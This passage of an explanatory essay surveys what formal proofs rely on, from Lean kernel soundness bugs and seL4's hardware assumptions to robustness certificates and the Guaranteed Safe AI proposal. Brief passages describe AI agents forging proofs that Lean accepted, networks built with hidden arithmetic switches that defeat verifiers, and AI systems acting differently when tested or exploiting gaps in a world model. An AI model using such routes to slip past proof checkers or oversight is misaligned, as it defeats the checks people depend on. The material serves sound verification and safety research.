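Comparator also lets a challenge leave a definition for the solver to fill in, but it can't check whether that definition is a satisfactory answer. Suppose someone writes a challenge asking for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false". A solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and trivially prove the equivalence. According to the documentation, somebody must always review such answers separately.

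### Auditing the axioms

Pollack's example of a file that might contain a proof of Fermat's last theorem is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic has announced a complete Lean proof of 13 million lines. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes a much shorter "proof" it produced, which Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct even though it was nonsense.

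The firm found the fault behind it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For certain extreme inputs, its logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. One proof method uses the definition, and another runs the compiled code and accepts its result. By using both, the proof could establish that an empty text is not empty, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's last theorem.

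The bug was outside Lean's kernel. Proofs depend on the faulty function only if they run compiled code, an optional feature whose use Lean records as an extra axiom. When Trail of Bits asked Lean to list the axioms behind its theorem, the list contained the three standard axioms and a fourth that assumed the compiled code was correct. A reader who knew the standard three would have seen from the list that the proof also relied on the compiler.

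An axiom audit takes seconds, but it can't reveal a kernel fault. If the kernel accepts an invalid step, the list of axioms the theorem depends on still looks normal. A malicious file could also tamper with the program that prints the list if both run in the same process, so Comparator checks the axioms after the export.

### Thirty-six checkers

After the Collatz case, the organisation behind Lean promised to invest in more testing and in more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena compares the checkers that exist by running each on a public collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, including some in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. They faced 97 invalid proofs, with these results:

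- 15 rejected all of them, among them the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean;
- 12 accepted none, but crashed, ran out of time or declined to answer on at least one;
- 9 accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six.

The Arena ranks checkers first by how many proofs they wrongly accept, ahead of wrongly rejected proofs and speed. That is the right order for trust, since a wrongly rejected proof wastes time but does not mislead anyone. Speed also matters, because people are more likely to run several checkers if each is quick. By the Arena's standardised measure, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest entry takes 63 seconds.

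Once somebody has added a false proof to a collection of known exploits as a test, the developers of every other checker can find out whether their own program accepts it. But the collection's 97 tests probably won't cover the next fault.

The 36 entries are also not independent of one another. Some are versions of one program for different platforms. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes that entry as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that some other checkers were not written from scratch. Someone who writes a checker from scratch still follows the same description of Lean's logic, often with the official source code at hand, and so may overlook what others overlooked. In the formula, copying raises $C$, and a large enough $C$ makes most of the 36 redundant.

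### Small kernels and rich ones

Paulson responded to the Collatz case with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He said he wasn't writing to gloat, since people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and might find a monstrous one tomorrow. But he thought there were lessons to learn.

The July fault is a good argument for a small kernel. Lean's kernel handles complicated data types itself, while Isabelle and HOL Light build them outside the kernel from simpler things the kernel already accepts, so a mistake in the construction normally causes an error message rather than a false theorem. At least two of the eight faults were in Lean's code for data types nested inside other data types, which has no counterpart in HOL Light's kernel. A kernel of a few hundred lines is also easier for people and AI systems to read, and easier to prove correct.

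Defenders of richer kernels argue that they keep proofs to a manageable size. Lean and Rocq keep each proof as an object that another program can check later. These objects would be far larger if every step had to be primitive, and the exported file for Mathlib is already 5.9 GB. HOL Light normally keeps only the theorem, so a second checker has nothing to check unless somebody records the steps, as Adams did for Flyspeck. A richer kernel can also run calculations within a proof, and some proofs would be impractically long without them.

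A short kernel can still depend on code outside it. HOL Light relies on the programming language OCaml to stop other code from creating theorems, so OCaml's implementation is part of the trusted base. Despite its small kernel, HOL Light accepted the false theorem that Adams had planted in Flyspeck. Reducing Lean's kernel to a few hundred lines would not have removed the overflowing counter in the runtime or the errors in GMP.

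Lean's developers have mostly added checks instead. The kernel generates rules for reasoning about each new data type. It used to accept its own rules unchecked, but now it verifies them like anything else. This makes the kernel longer, but a fault in the code that generates the rules will usually lead to a rejected definition instead of a false theorem. The new checks are partly redundant with the old code, and Fonseca and colleagues credited such redundancy for the absence of protocol bugs in verified systems.

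A separate small checker can offer some of the benefits of both designs. The large kernel stays fast and convenient for everyday work, and the small checker rechecks important results. Breitner's new checker, lean-inductive-models, caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built on the stored-answers fault.

### Repair and discovery

Lean's developers have repaired reported faults quickly. They fixed the Collatz fault an hour after the report. For the text-cutting function, they merged a repair to the dangerous part in about three hours and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Users are protected only after they update.

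It is harder to tell whether the faults are running out. Lean's release notes of 14 September highlight no kernel soundness faults beyond Selsam's three from August, and by late November the official kernel was rejecting every invalid proof in the Arena. This is encouraging, but a pause in reports could mean either that few faults are left or that fewer people were looking, and nobody has published how much searching it took to find the known faults. It would be useful to measure the number of new faults found per thousand hours of search by the best available model. If that number fell from one release to the next even as the models improved, it would be good evidence that repairs were reducing the number of faults left to find.

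Verifying a checker can also uncover faults. Carneiro found a soundness bug while verifying Lean4Lean. A finished proof that a checker is correct would cover inputs that no searcher has thought of yet, but it wouldn't rule out faults beneath the checker, like the overflowing counter.

Being able to recheck proofs gives defenders a large advantage. A forged proof that was accepted in July fails when rerun on a repaired kernel, and rechecking all of Mathlib takes about half an hour. People who keep the proof files can therefore correct past mistakes each time a checker improves. But the correction may come too late for a team that has already deployed the program relying on the forged proof.

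## How far can proof reach into hardware?

A correct checker ensures that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the program the theorem describes still has to run on a physical machine. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, publish a list of what their proofs assume about that machine and have been trying to shorten it since 2009.

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel cut down to the functions that need full control of the processor. File systems, device drivers and other services run on top of it as ordinary programs. Nothing protects a computer from its own kernel, so a bug there can do any amount of damage.

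*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the original proof, which covered about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes only what the kernel does. For example, it allows the kernel to run any ready program next. A detailed specification fixes the rule for choosing, and the C code implements that rule with linked lists. The team proved in Isabelle that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows.

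The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The team found 160 bugs in the C code while connecting it to the detailed specification. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole, so the proof removed a good deal of doubt.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The table sorts the assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* into inherited and added ones. Two of them belong partly to each kind.

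| Subject | What the proofs assume | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | Inherited |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines put the kernel into a correct starting state | Inherited |
| Hardware | It works, and nobody has tampered with it | Inherited |
| | It behaves as the formal model predicts | Added |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel's assembly code manages them correctly | Inherited |
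| | They have no other effect on what the kernel does | Added |
| The kernel's own memory | The developers found every condition it needs to behave normally | Added |
| Devices with direct memory access | They are absent, or they don't overwrite the kernel | Inherited |
| Timing (secrecy proof only) | Nobody can learn secrets from how long operations take | Inherited |
| Logic and Isabelle | The logic is consistent, and Isabelle checked this proof correctly | Added |

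seL4's assembly and boot code are ordinary unproved software, which its developers review by hand. Every kernel has such code. A proof could cover both in principle, and the team had already verified a design of the boot code for an earlier version of the kernel.

Caches and address translation are harder to deal with. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in caches. It also translates a program's addresses into physical addresses, using tables that the kernel maintains, and stores recent translations in a *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB). Suppose the kernel takes a block of memory away from one program and gives it to another. If it fails to clear the old translation from the TLB, the first program can still read the block. seL4's proofs wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because their model leaves out the TLB. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* calls a proof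 that includes the TLB a "hitherto-unsolved problem" and lists it among the group's current research.

The translation tables also affect the kernel, since its own reads and writes go through them. The developers assume that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and they justify this by proving a list of conditions about the tables. The machine-checked proof does not show that the list is complete, so readers have to "trust us that we got all necessary conditions", as the developers put it.

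A device with direct memory access, such as a network card, bypasses the processor's memory protection when it writes data. If its driver gives it a wrong address, it can overwrite the kernel. The driver therefore needs a proof of its own before seL4's guarantees apply. Some computers have hardware that limits which addresses a device can reach, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes this hardware into account.

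In *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*, Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) describe how a team member with no experience of verification rewrote an Ethernet driver for an seL4-based system in a new language, Pancake, and verified it, which took about three person-months. The proof shows, among other things, that the driver keeps to its own regions of memory. It assumes that the network card behaves as documented, and it relies on an unverified translator and on automated provers. But drivers account for most of the 1,057 vulnerabilities reported in Linux between 2018 and 2022, so an unverified driver deserves much less trust than the card, the translator or the provers.

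The secrecy proof covers leaks through data that the kernel stores, but the developers state that its model omits timing. The proof therefore does not show that secrets never leak. An unverified kernel also leaks through timing, so verification makes matters worse only for people who think the proof rules out timing leaks.

### What changed after 2009

In 2009 the developers also had to assume that GCC translated the C code correctly and that their formal model of C was accurate. They later built a tool that tries to prove, for each build, that GCC's machine code does what the C code does, using the University of Cambridge's formal description of Arm's instructions. If GCC mistranslates part of the kernel, the proof fails. The same check would expose a tampered compiler of the kind Thompson described, unless the attacker had also corrupted the checking tools.

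Removing the need to trust the compiler introduced new assumptions. Users now rely on the description of Arm's instructions, on HOL4, and on two *solvers*, SONOLAR and Z3, which decide automatically whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers are large programs, and seL4's developers concede that these two give less assurance than Isabelle does. Users are still better off, because a mistranslation by GCC can now break the guarantee only if the tools also miss it. In an older version of the page, seL4's developers wrote that they were working to move this step entirely into Isabelle, but the current version doesn't mention this.

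Only some versions of the kernel have the check. seL4's list of configurations includes it for one ARMv7 board, though Trustworthy Systems also claims it for 64-bit RISC-V. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the company Proofcraft has finished the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm, which holds under the published assumptions. On 64-bit x86 processors, the proof covers the C code except for an optimised path for the most frequent requests, and users still have to trust the compiler.

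seL4's developers report no functional-correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than fifteen years of testing and use. In that time they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware. They also found defects in versions without a proof, such as the one for several processor cores. They are judging their own work and give no counts, but the faults were in the parts that the proof left out, as they were in CompCert.

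### Verified processors

To go lower, engineers have to prove that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues did this for CakeML, whose compiler Candle also uses, in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019). They designed a simple processor called Silver, described its circuit in Verilog, a standard hardware language, and proved that the circuit follows a formal description of Silver's instructions. The compiler's correctness theorem uses the same description, so they could combine the two theorems into one.

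One of their examples is a program that counts words. The combined theorem applies when the input is no longer than about 5 MB, memory starts with the right contents, and the components around the processor behave as modelled. It describes the circuit's behaviour without mentioning the processor's instructions. It guarantees that the circuit will eventually halt, having printed the correct word count, unless it runs out of memory first.

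Users still have to trust that the formal model of Verilog matches the commercial tools that turned the design into a working chip, and that those tools have no bugs. They also have to trust the chip, the memory, and a Python script on a neighbouring Linux computer that loads the program and handles its output. Lööw and colleagues say they could easily replace the script with something simpler. But users no longer have to trust an operating system, a formal model of x86 or Arm instructions, or the match between that model and a commercial chip. Silver is much slower than a commercial chip, taking about four hours to compile a one-line program that an Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds.

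Proving the compiler's assumptions also exposed mistakes in them. The compiler's main theorem had included inconsistent requirements on how addresses align in memory, and no one had noticed. As in the AWS unit proofs, contradictory assumptions make a theorem vacuous. Lööw and colleagues easily repaired the requirements. The theorem also lets a compiled program stop early if it runs out of memory, and the compiler had been using the same exit for programs that failed its start-up checks. The first programs on Silver failed those checks because the memory layout was slightly wrong, so they stopped without doing anything useful, which the theorem allowed.

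Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, verified an application, its drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor in one proof. They wanted to catch mismatches between neighbouring layers, such as the one Heiser feared between seL4's and CompCert's interpretations of C. When both layers are proved against the same model, a mismatch makes one of the proofs fail. The system is small, however. Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't need an operating system and that its developers reported a tenfold slowdown.

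Commercial processors are much harder to describe than Silver. Arm's specification has 43,000 lines for its main architecture, more than four times the length of seL4's verified code, and 15,000 for a smaller one. Reid, then working at Arm, argued in his talk *How can you trust formally verified software?* that such specifications are part of the trusted base and are too large to be "obviously correct".

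Arm therefore tests its specifications as if they were programs. Engineers ran 11,000 test programs on them, about two billion instructions. They also compared the specifications with processor designs, where a disagreement means one of the two is wrong. Finally, they checked the smaller specification against general rules. One rule concerns *lockup*, a state the processor enters when it can't recover from an error. A processor in lockup must not fetch instructions, and it may leave only through certain events, such as a reset. By the time of the talk, checks against rules like this had found 12 bugs.

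A proof about a program depends only on the parts of the hardware specification that the program uses, so verifying a 10,000-line kernel doesn't require trusting all 43,000 lines of the specification. Chip designers, compiler writers and verifiers can also all work from the same specification, which gives them many chances to find a mistake in it.

### Spectre, Meltdown and timing

None of these proofs limits what someone can learn from a processor's timing, which Spectre and Meltdown exploit. To save time, a modern processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions that follow. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but any memory it fetched stays in the cache. If a secret determined which memory was fetched, an attacker can discover the secret by timing later reads, because cached data arrives sooner. Every instruction gave its documented result,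 so a proof about results can't rule out the attack.

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) adds timing to the model. Its contract, about 700 lines long, defines what each instruction does and what its timing may reveal. The timing of an addition must reveal nothing. Reading from memory may reveal the address but not the data. Multiplication may reveal whether one of the numbers is zero, because some circuits multiply by zero faster. Programmers then have to keep secrets out of anything the contract allows timing to reveal.

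The guarantee can be written as a formula. Let $P$ be the public data, including the program, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two possible secrets. Let $L_n(P, S)$ be everything the contract reveals in the first $n$ steps, and let $T_m(P, S)$ be what an outsider sees at the processor's outputs in the first $m$ clock cycles. In the simplest case, without interrupts or outside input, the guarantee is that for every $P$,

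$$\big(\forall S_1, S_2, n.\; L_n(P,S_1) = L_n(P,S_2)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\forall S_1, S_2, m.\; T_m(P,S_1) = T_m(P,S_2)\big).$$

If the contract reveals nothing about the secret, neither does the processor's timing. The formula doesn't refer to caches or guesses, so the guarantee also covers timing attacks that nobody has thought of yet. This partly addresses the worry that the list of assumptions is incomplete.

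A specification usually lets the processor choose after which instruction to respond to an interrupt. A design could leak a secret bit by responding at once if the bit is 1 and a moment later if it is 0. An ordinary correctness proof would accept this design because the specification allows both. Granite also requires that such choices depend only on public information.

Lau and colleagues proved the guarantee for a processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts. They then compiled a Salsa20 cipher program with standard tools and ran a verified analysis to confirm that the information exposed under the contract doesn't include the program's secrets. Together, the proofs give a theorem about the program running on the circuit that doesn't require trust in the contract or the compiler. It still requires trust in a model of the memory system, a model of the outside world, the definition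 of what an attacker can see, Rocq's kernel, and about 200 lines of code that print the circuit as Verilog.

A better model can therefore cover attacks like Spectre, at least on a processor that engineers design and verify for the purpose. Granite's processor runs a small part of the RISC-V instruction set, one thread at a time, and its designers have not yet built it into a complete chip. The proof does not cover leaks through power consumption, nor does it apply to the processors people already own, whose timing users still have to trust. For example, the verified library HACL\* assumes that multiplying integers always takes the same time, which is false on some ARM and older Intel-compatible processors.

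### Rowhammer

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows. This happened in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Google researchers used the effect, known as Rowhammer, to take control of a Linux system from an ordinary program. In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google did the same on recent DDR5 memory, despite its built-in defences.

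seL4's proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Rowhammer threatens that assumption more seriously than cosmic rays do, because a hostile program can cause the fault deliberately by reading memory repeatedly. In the formal model, reads never change memory, no matter how many there are.

A better model could include the effect. It might state that a row keeps its contents as long as the processor accesses the neighbouring rows fewer than $N$ times before the row is next refreshed. Engineers could then prove that the memory controller always refreshes the row in time. But they would have to find $N$ by measuring physical chips. It varies from chip to chip, and it has dropped as cells have shrunk, from about 139,000 in tests in 2014 to under 10,000 for some chips in 2020. The proof would hold only for chips whose real limit is at least the $N$ in the model.

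### Attackers who can touch the machine

Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors with *trusted execution* features, which are meant to protect a program even from the computer's owner. The Intel and AMD versions encrypt the program's memory. The processor also signs a statement of which program is running, so that a cloud customer can check this remotely. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on such systems, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, they placed a device between the processor and its memory and watched or redirected the encrypted traffic. They obtained protected data and, in some cases, the keys that sign the statements. The equipment cost between about 50 and 1,000 dollars.

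The same data at the same address always encrypted to the same result, so an observer could tell when a value repeated. A model in which the attacker controls the connection to memory would cover these attacks, because the repetition would make any attempt to prove secrecy fail. The designers didn't need a proof to discover this weakness. Stronger protection slows memory down, and the first version of Intel's system, which could detect an attacker replaying old data, protected only a small amount of memory. Intel and AMD responded that they had not designed the products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

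The difficulty is mostly the cost of hardware that would satisfy the better model. Even that model would leave out an attacker who opens the chip or measures its power consumption. seL4 and Granite both exclude physical tampering, so their guarantees don't apply when the person holding the machine is the attacker.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

Manufacturing defects or wear cause some processors to give wrong answers without reporting an error. Often they fail only on certain instructions or data, or at certain temperatures. Google engineers reported in 2021 a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. A 2023 study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found a rate of 3.61 in 10,000. Meta's engineers have reported a rate of about one device in a thousand in their data centres.

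For the owner of one computer, Alibaba's rate is a small risk. In a data centre with 10,000 processors, the chance that at least one is faulty, if defects are independent, is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000361)^{10000} \approx 0.97.$$

A defective chip doesn't follow its design, so a better model of the design doesn't help. Engineers can instead model the failures. For example, they can run a calculation on three processors, take the majority answer, and prove that this answer is right if at most one processor is wrong. They then have to assume only that no two processors fail on the same calculation, rather than that a particular processor works. The new assumption is much safer, but it still needs evidence from measurement, since processors from the same batch may share a defect.

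seL4's developers conclude that "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world" will always remain, and that people have to validate it by other means. This is Fetzer's point again, and defective processors are the clearest case for it. The bottom level can still move a long way down. In 2009 seL4's users had to trust a compiler, and for small systems Silver and Granite have since replaced trust in the whole processor with trust in its physical components and in the tools that build it.

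The other means are mostly testing and measurement. seL4's developers test the code that manages caches especially heavily, because the proof assumes it is correct. Operators of large data centres keep testing processors after installing them. Measurement produces failure rates, which most of the evidence about specifications and proof checkers does not. Rushby guessed a figure of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for faults in a careful formal analysis, including its specification and tools. Alibaba's rate of defective processors is $3.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The comparison is rough, since a defective processor may never go wrong on the program in question, but it suggests that for a small and carefully verified program the hardware may be as doubtful as the proof.

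All software inherits this doubt from the hardware it runs on, so the doubt gives no reason to prefer unverified software, but it limits what more proof can achieve. Once the doubt about the software itself is down to a few chances in ten thousand, a team will usually gain more by running important calculations on two processors and comparing the answers than by proving more about the code.

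## What can be proved about AI systems themselves?

Engineers designed seL4, CompCert and Silver part by part, so they could state what each part was for. In a neural network, training instead sets millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and people then find out by experiment what the network does. "Verifying AI" can therefore mean proving things about three different objects, each with its own trusted base.

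| What the proof is about | Example of a guarantee | Added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Code that an AI system writes | Decompressing a compressed file gives back the original | The specification, the model of the programming language, the proof checker and its logic |
| The outputs of a neural network | Small changes to a given photo don't change its label | The same kinds, plus a model of the arithmetic that the network runs on |
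| The effects of an AI system on the world | The system never injures anyone | The same kinds, plus a model of the world and a definition of injury |

The trusted base for code is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the program, as with lean-zip. This applies even to software that runs AI systems. Donaldson is working on Keystone, a project to build verified software for serving language models. Such software passes users' requests to the network and returns its answers. A proof about it might show that no user ever receives another user's answers, but it couldn't show that an answer is true or harmless, because that depends on the network's weights.

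### What a robustness certificate states

Most proofs about networks concern classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. The network $f$ computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Researchers have long known that a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to people, can change its label. A *robustness certificate* rules this out near one particular input $x^*$. If $c$ is the label of $x^*$, the certificate states that

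$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x^*\| \leq \epsilon \text{ and every class } i:\quad f_c(x) - f_i(x) \geq 0.$$

Here $\|x - x^*\|$ is the distance between $x$ and $x^*$, for example the largest change to any pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance the certificate covers.

A toy network with two inputs and two classes computes $h = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, and the first class leads the second by $g = 2h - 0.2$. At $x^* = (1,\, 0.5)$ the lead is 0.8. If each input may change by up to 0.1, then $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference, and therefore $h$, lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so $g$ lies between 0.4 and 1.2. The lead stays positive, so no such change can alter the label. This method, *interval bound propagation*, works the same way through a network with many layers.

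The method is *sound*, meaning that every property it reports as true is true. But it isn't *complete*, because it misses some true properties. It doesn't track how quantities are related, so it would give $x_1 - x_1$ a range from −0.2 to 0.2 instead of exactly 0. Complete methods exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so they can become too slow to use on large networks.

Even a perfect certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input, and a new photo will probably lie outside every neighbourhood that anyone has checked. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same within that neighbourhood, even if the label is wrong. For example, if a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate can guarantee that it makes the same mistake on every similar picture.

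People want a proof that a neural network labels stop signs correctly, but that would require a formal definition of what a stop sign looks like. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control*, a proposal for self-driving cars, that engineers use machine learning for perception because they can't write such a definition.

### Networks on real hardware

The toy calculation used exact numbers, but computers mostly run networks in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used these rounding errors to find counterexamples showing that two verifiers were unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) notes that this attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision, and describes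 a problem that remains when the precision is the same.

In floating point, the order of addition can change the result. Double precision can't represent $2^{53} + 1$, so it rounds the number down to $2^{53}$. Therefore

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

Suppose a class's lead equals this sum minus 0.5. A verifier that adds in the second order finds a lead of 0.5 and certifies the label. If the running network adds in the first order, the lead is −0.5 and the label changes. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because 0.5 is already the correct answer for real numbers.

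Parallel hardware often changes the order in which it adds numbers from one run to the next. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and one layer of a network may add thousands. Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods cover the running network's result if the orders that produce the smallest and largest results are known. They argue that finding guarantees for every order takes far more computation. A verifier could instead widen its intervals enough to allow for any order, but then it might fail to certify many good networks.

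Szász and colleagues also built networks that exploit the gap deliberately. These networks use a sum like the one above, whose value depends on the order or precision of the hardware's arithmetic, as a switch that changes their answers on the targeted machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch, so ordinary rounding should matter mainly where two classes are nearly tied. But anyone who receives a certified network from a stranger has to consider that it might contain one. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to avoid the problem. It stores every number with the same number of decimal or binary places, so unless a sum overflows, it is exact and the order of addition doesn't matter.

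The verifier may also be wrong. Many complete verifiers rely on large solvers, and Szász and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited numerical errors inside one. The remedy, which Harder used for sorting networks, is to have the verifier output a proof that a small separate program checks. For the toy network, such a proof would show that a negative lead is impossible in both cases that the "max" allows.

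1. If $h = 0$, then $x_1 \leq x_2$. But $x_1 \geq 0.9$ and $x_2 \leq 0.6$, which would give $0.9 \leq 0.6$.
2. If $h = x_1 - x_2$, a negative lead means $2x_1 - 2x_2 < 0.2$. But doubling the limits on the inputs gives $2x_1 - 2x_2 \geq 1.8 - 1.2 = 0.6$.

The proof only has to list the cases and the multiplier for each inequality. The checker multiplies and adds using exact fractions, so it needs none of the solver's heuristics. The number of cases can double with each additional "max", so proofs about large networks may be very large. A proof-producing verifier removes doubt about the solver, but its proof is about real numbers, so the running network may still behave differently from the mathematical one.

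### Guarantees about the world

Nobody is hurt by a wrong label as such. People are hurt by what happens next, and a proof about that needs a description of the surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of the world model;
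- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that testing alone can't give high confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. They cite bridges as a precedent for the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. But the comparison is optimistic, because bridges have to withstand wind and traffic rather than attackers looking for their weakest point.

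World models vary widely in quality. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is among the weakest that Dalrymple and colleagues consider. A model of causes and effects that experts have audited line by line is better, and a model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics is better still. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows each person a set of possible actions, and the system has to be safe whichever ones they choose. This avoids predicting what people will do, but if the set is too large, no useful action will count as safe. For example, a car that must allow for any pedestrian jumping in front of it can hardly move.

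The guarantee can also include doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, a proof covering $n$ steps gives a probability of safety of at least

$$(1 - \delta)^n.$$

With $\delta = 0.0001$, this is 0.99 for a hundred steps but 0.37 for ten thousand. The formula is easy to apply, but $\delta$ is as hard to estimate as the probability of imperfection was for Littlewood and Rushby.

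The safety specification may be even harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast specifications that engineers routinely write, such as "the drone stays inside this region", with a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a precise definition would need a very detailed world model. They also consider prohibiting only advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but the proof would then have to establish what a network believes.

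### "The only path"

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their framework deserves much more work. Tegmark and Omohundro had already made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false or do something provably impossible.

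"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building proof requirements into the machinery that an AI system needs. Processors would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and DNA synthesisers and drones would operate only with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify large networks directly, because the insides of a language model look too messy. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof, and people would run only that code.

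Some skills may be lost in that rewriting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their own mother. This restriction is severe because perception is one of the main reasons for using neural networks.

A proof that something is impossible also shows only that it is impossible in the model. In seL4's model, reading memory never changes it, but an attacker using Rowhammer can change memory by reading it. A superintelligent system couldn't make a valid proof invalid, but it could look for places where the physical world differs from the model. AI systems have already found faults that made Lean's kernel accept false theorems. Developers can repair those faults, so they are a smaller problem than errors in a model of biology.

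### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof about the physical behaviour of any engineered machine. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the result covered bugs in the code and not the landing itself. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate to about 40%.

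The objection is strongest in biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, which its developers had chosen because it was unusually simple. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. Simulating a body would also require data on its initial state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that acquiring the missing knowledge would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

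A reader commenting on Dickson's essay replies that this objection concerns a much harder task than the one proposed. The proof need only show that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, not that all its products are harmless. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software allows no output whose string of letters matches an entry on a list. The proof would replace trust in the software with trust in the list, which biologists can read and extend. But the list can't contain a pathogen that nobody has thought of, and an AI system able to design a new one is among the dangers that motivated the proposal.

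Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three answers. One is that the guarantee can account for doubt about the model, as $(1 - \delta)^n$ does. Another is that AI dangerous enough to worry about must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. The dangerous AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can read.

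Their third answer, which bears directly on whether trust has only moved, is that every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This is right. Doing without a world model doesn't make testing better, because testers still assume that the situations they tried resemble the ones to come. However, writing an assumption down makes it easier to check without making it true, and a full model of an economy or an epidemic might be too long for anyone to check.

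Dickson also asks how a customer could know that a machine is the one described in the proof. A proof is enough in ordinary mathematics, but a physical machine might contain a faulty part or a hidden backdoor, and a chatbot may run on a computer the customer never sees. Guaranteeing that the machine matches the proof would therefore require continual inspection, which AI companies might refuse. Processors that sign a statement of which program they are running solve part of this problem, but researchers have extracted the signing keys from some of them.

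Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with modelling the world, and events have so far fitted that part of his forecast. By 2026 AI systems were writing thousands of lines of accepted proof in a few days, but the best examples still concerned mathematics and software.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded the programme and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that allows an action only if it comes with a proof of safety.

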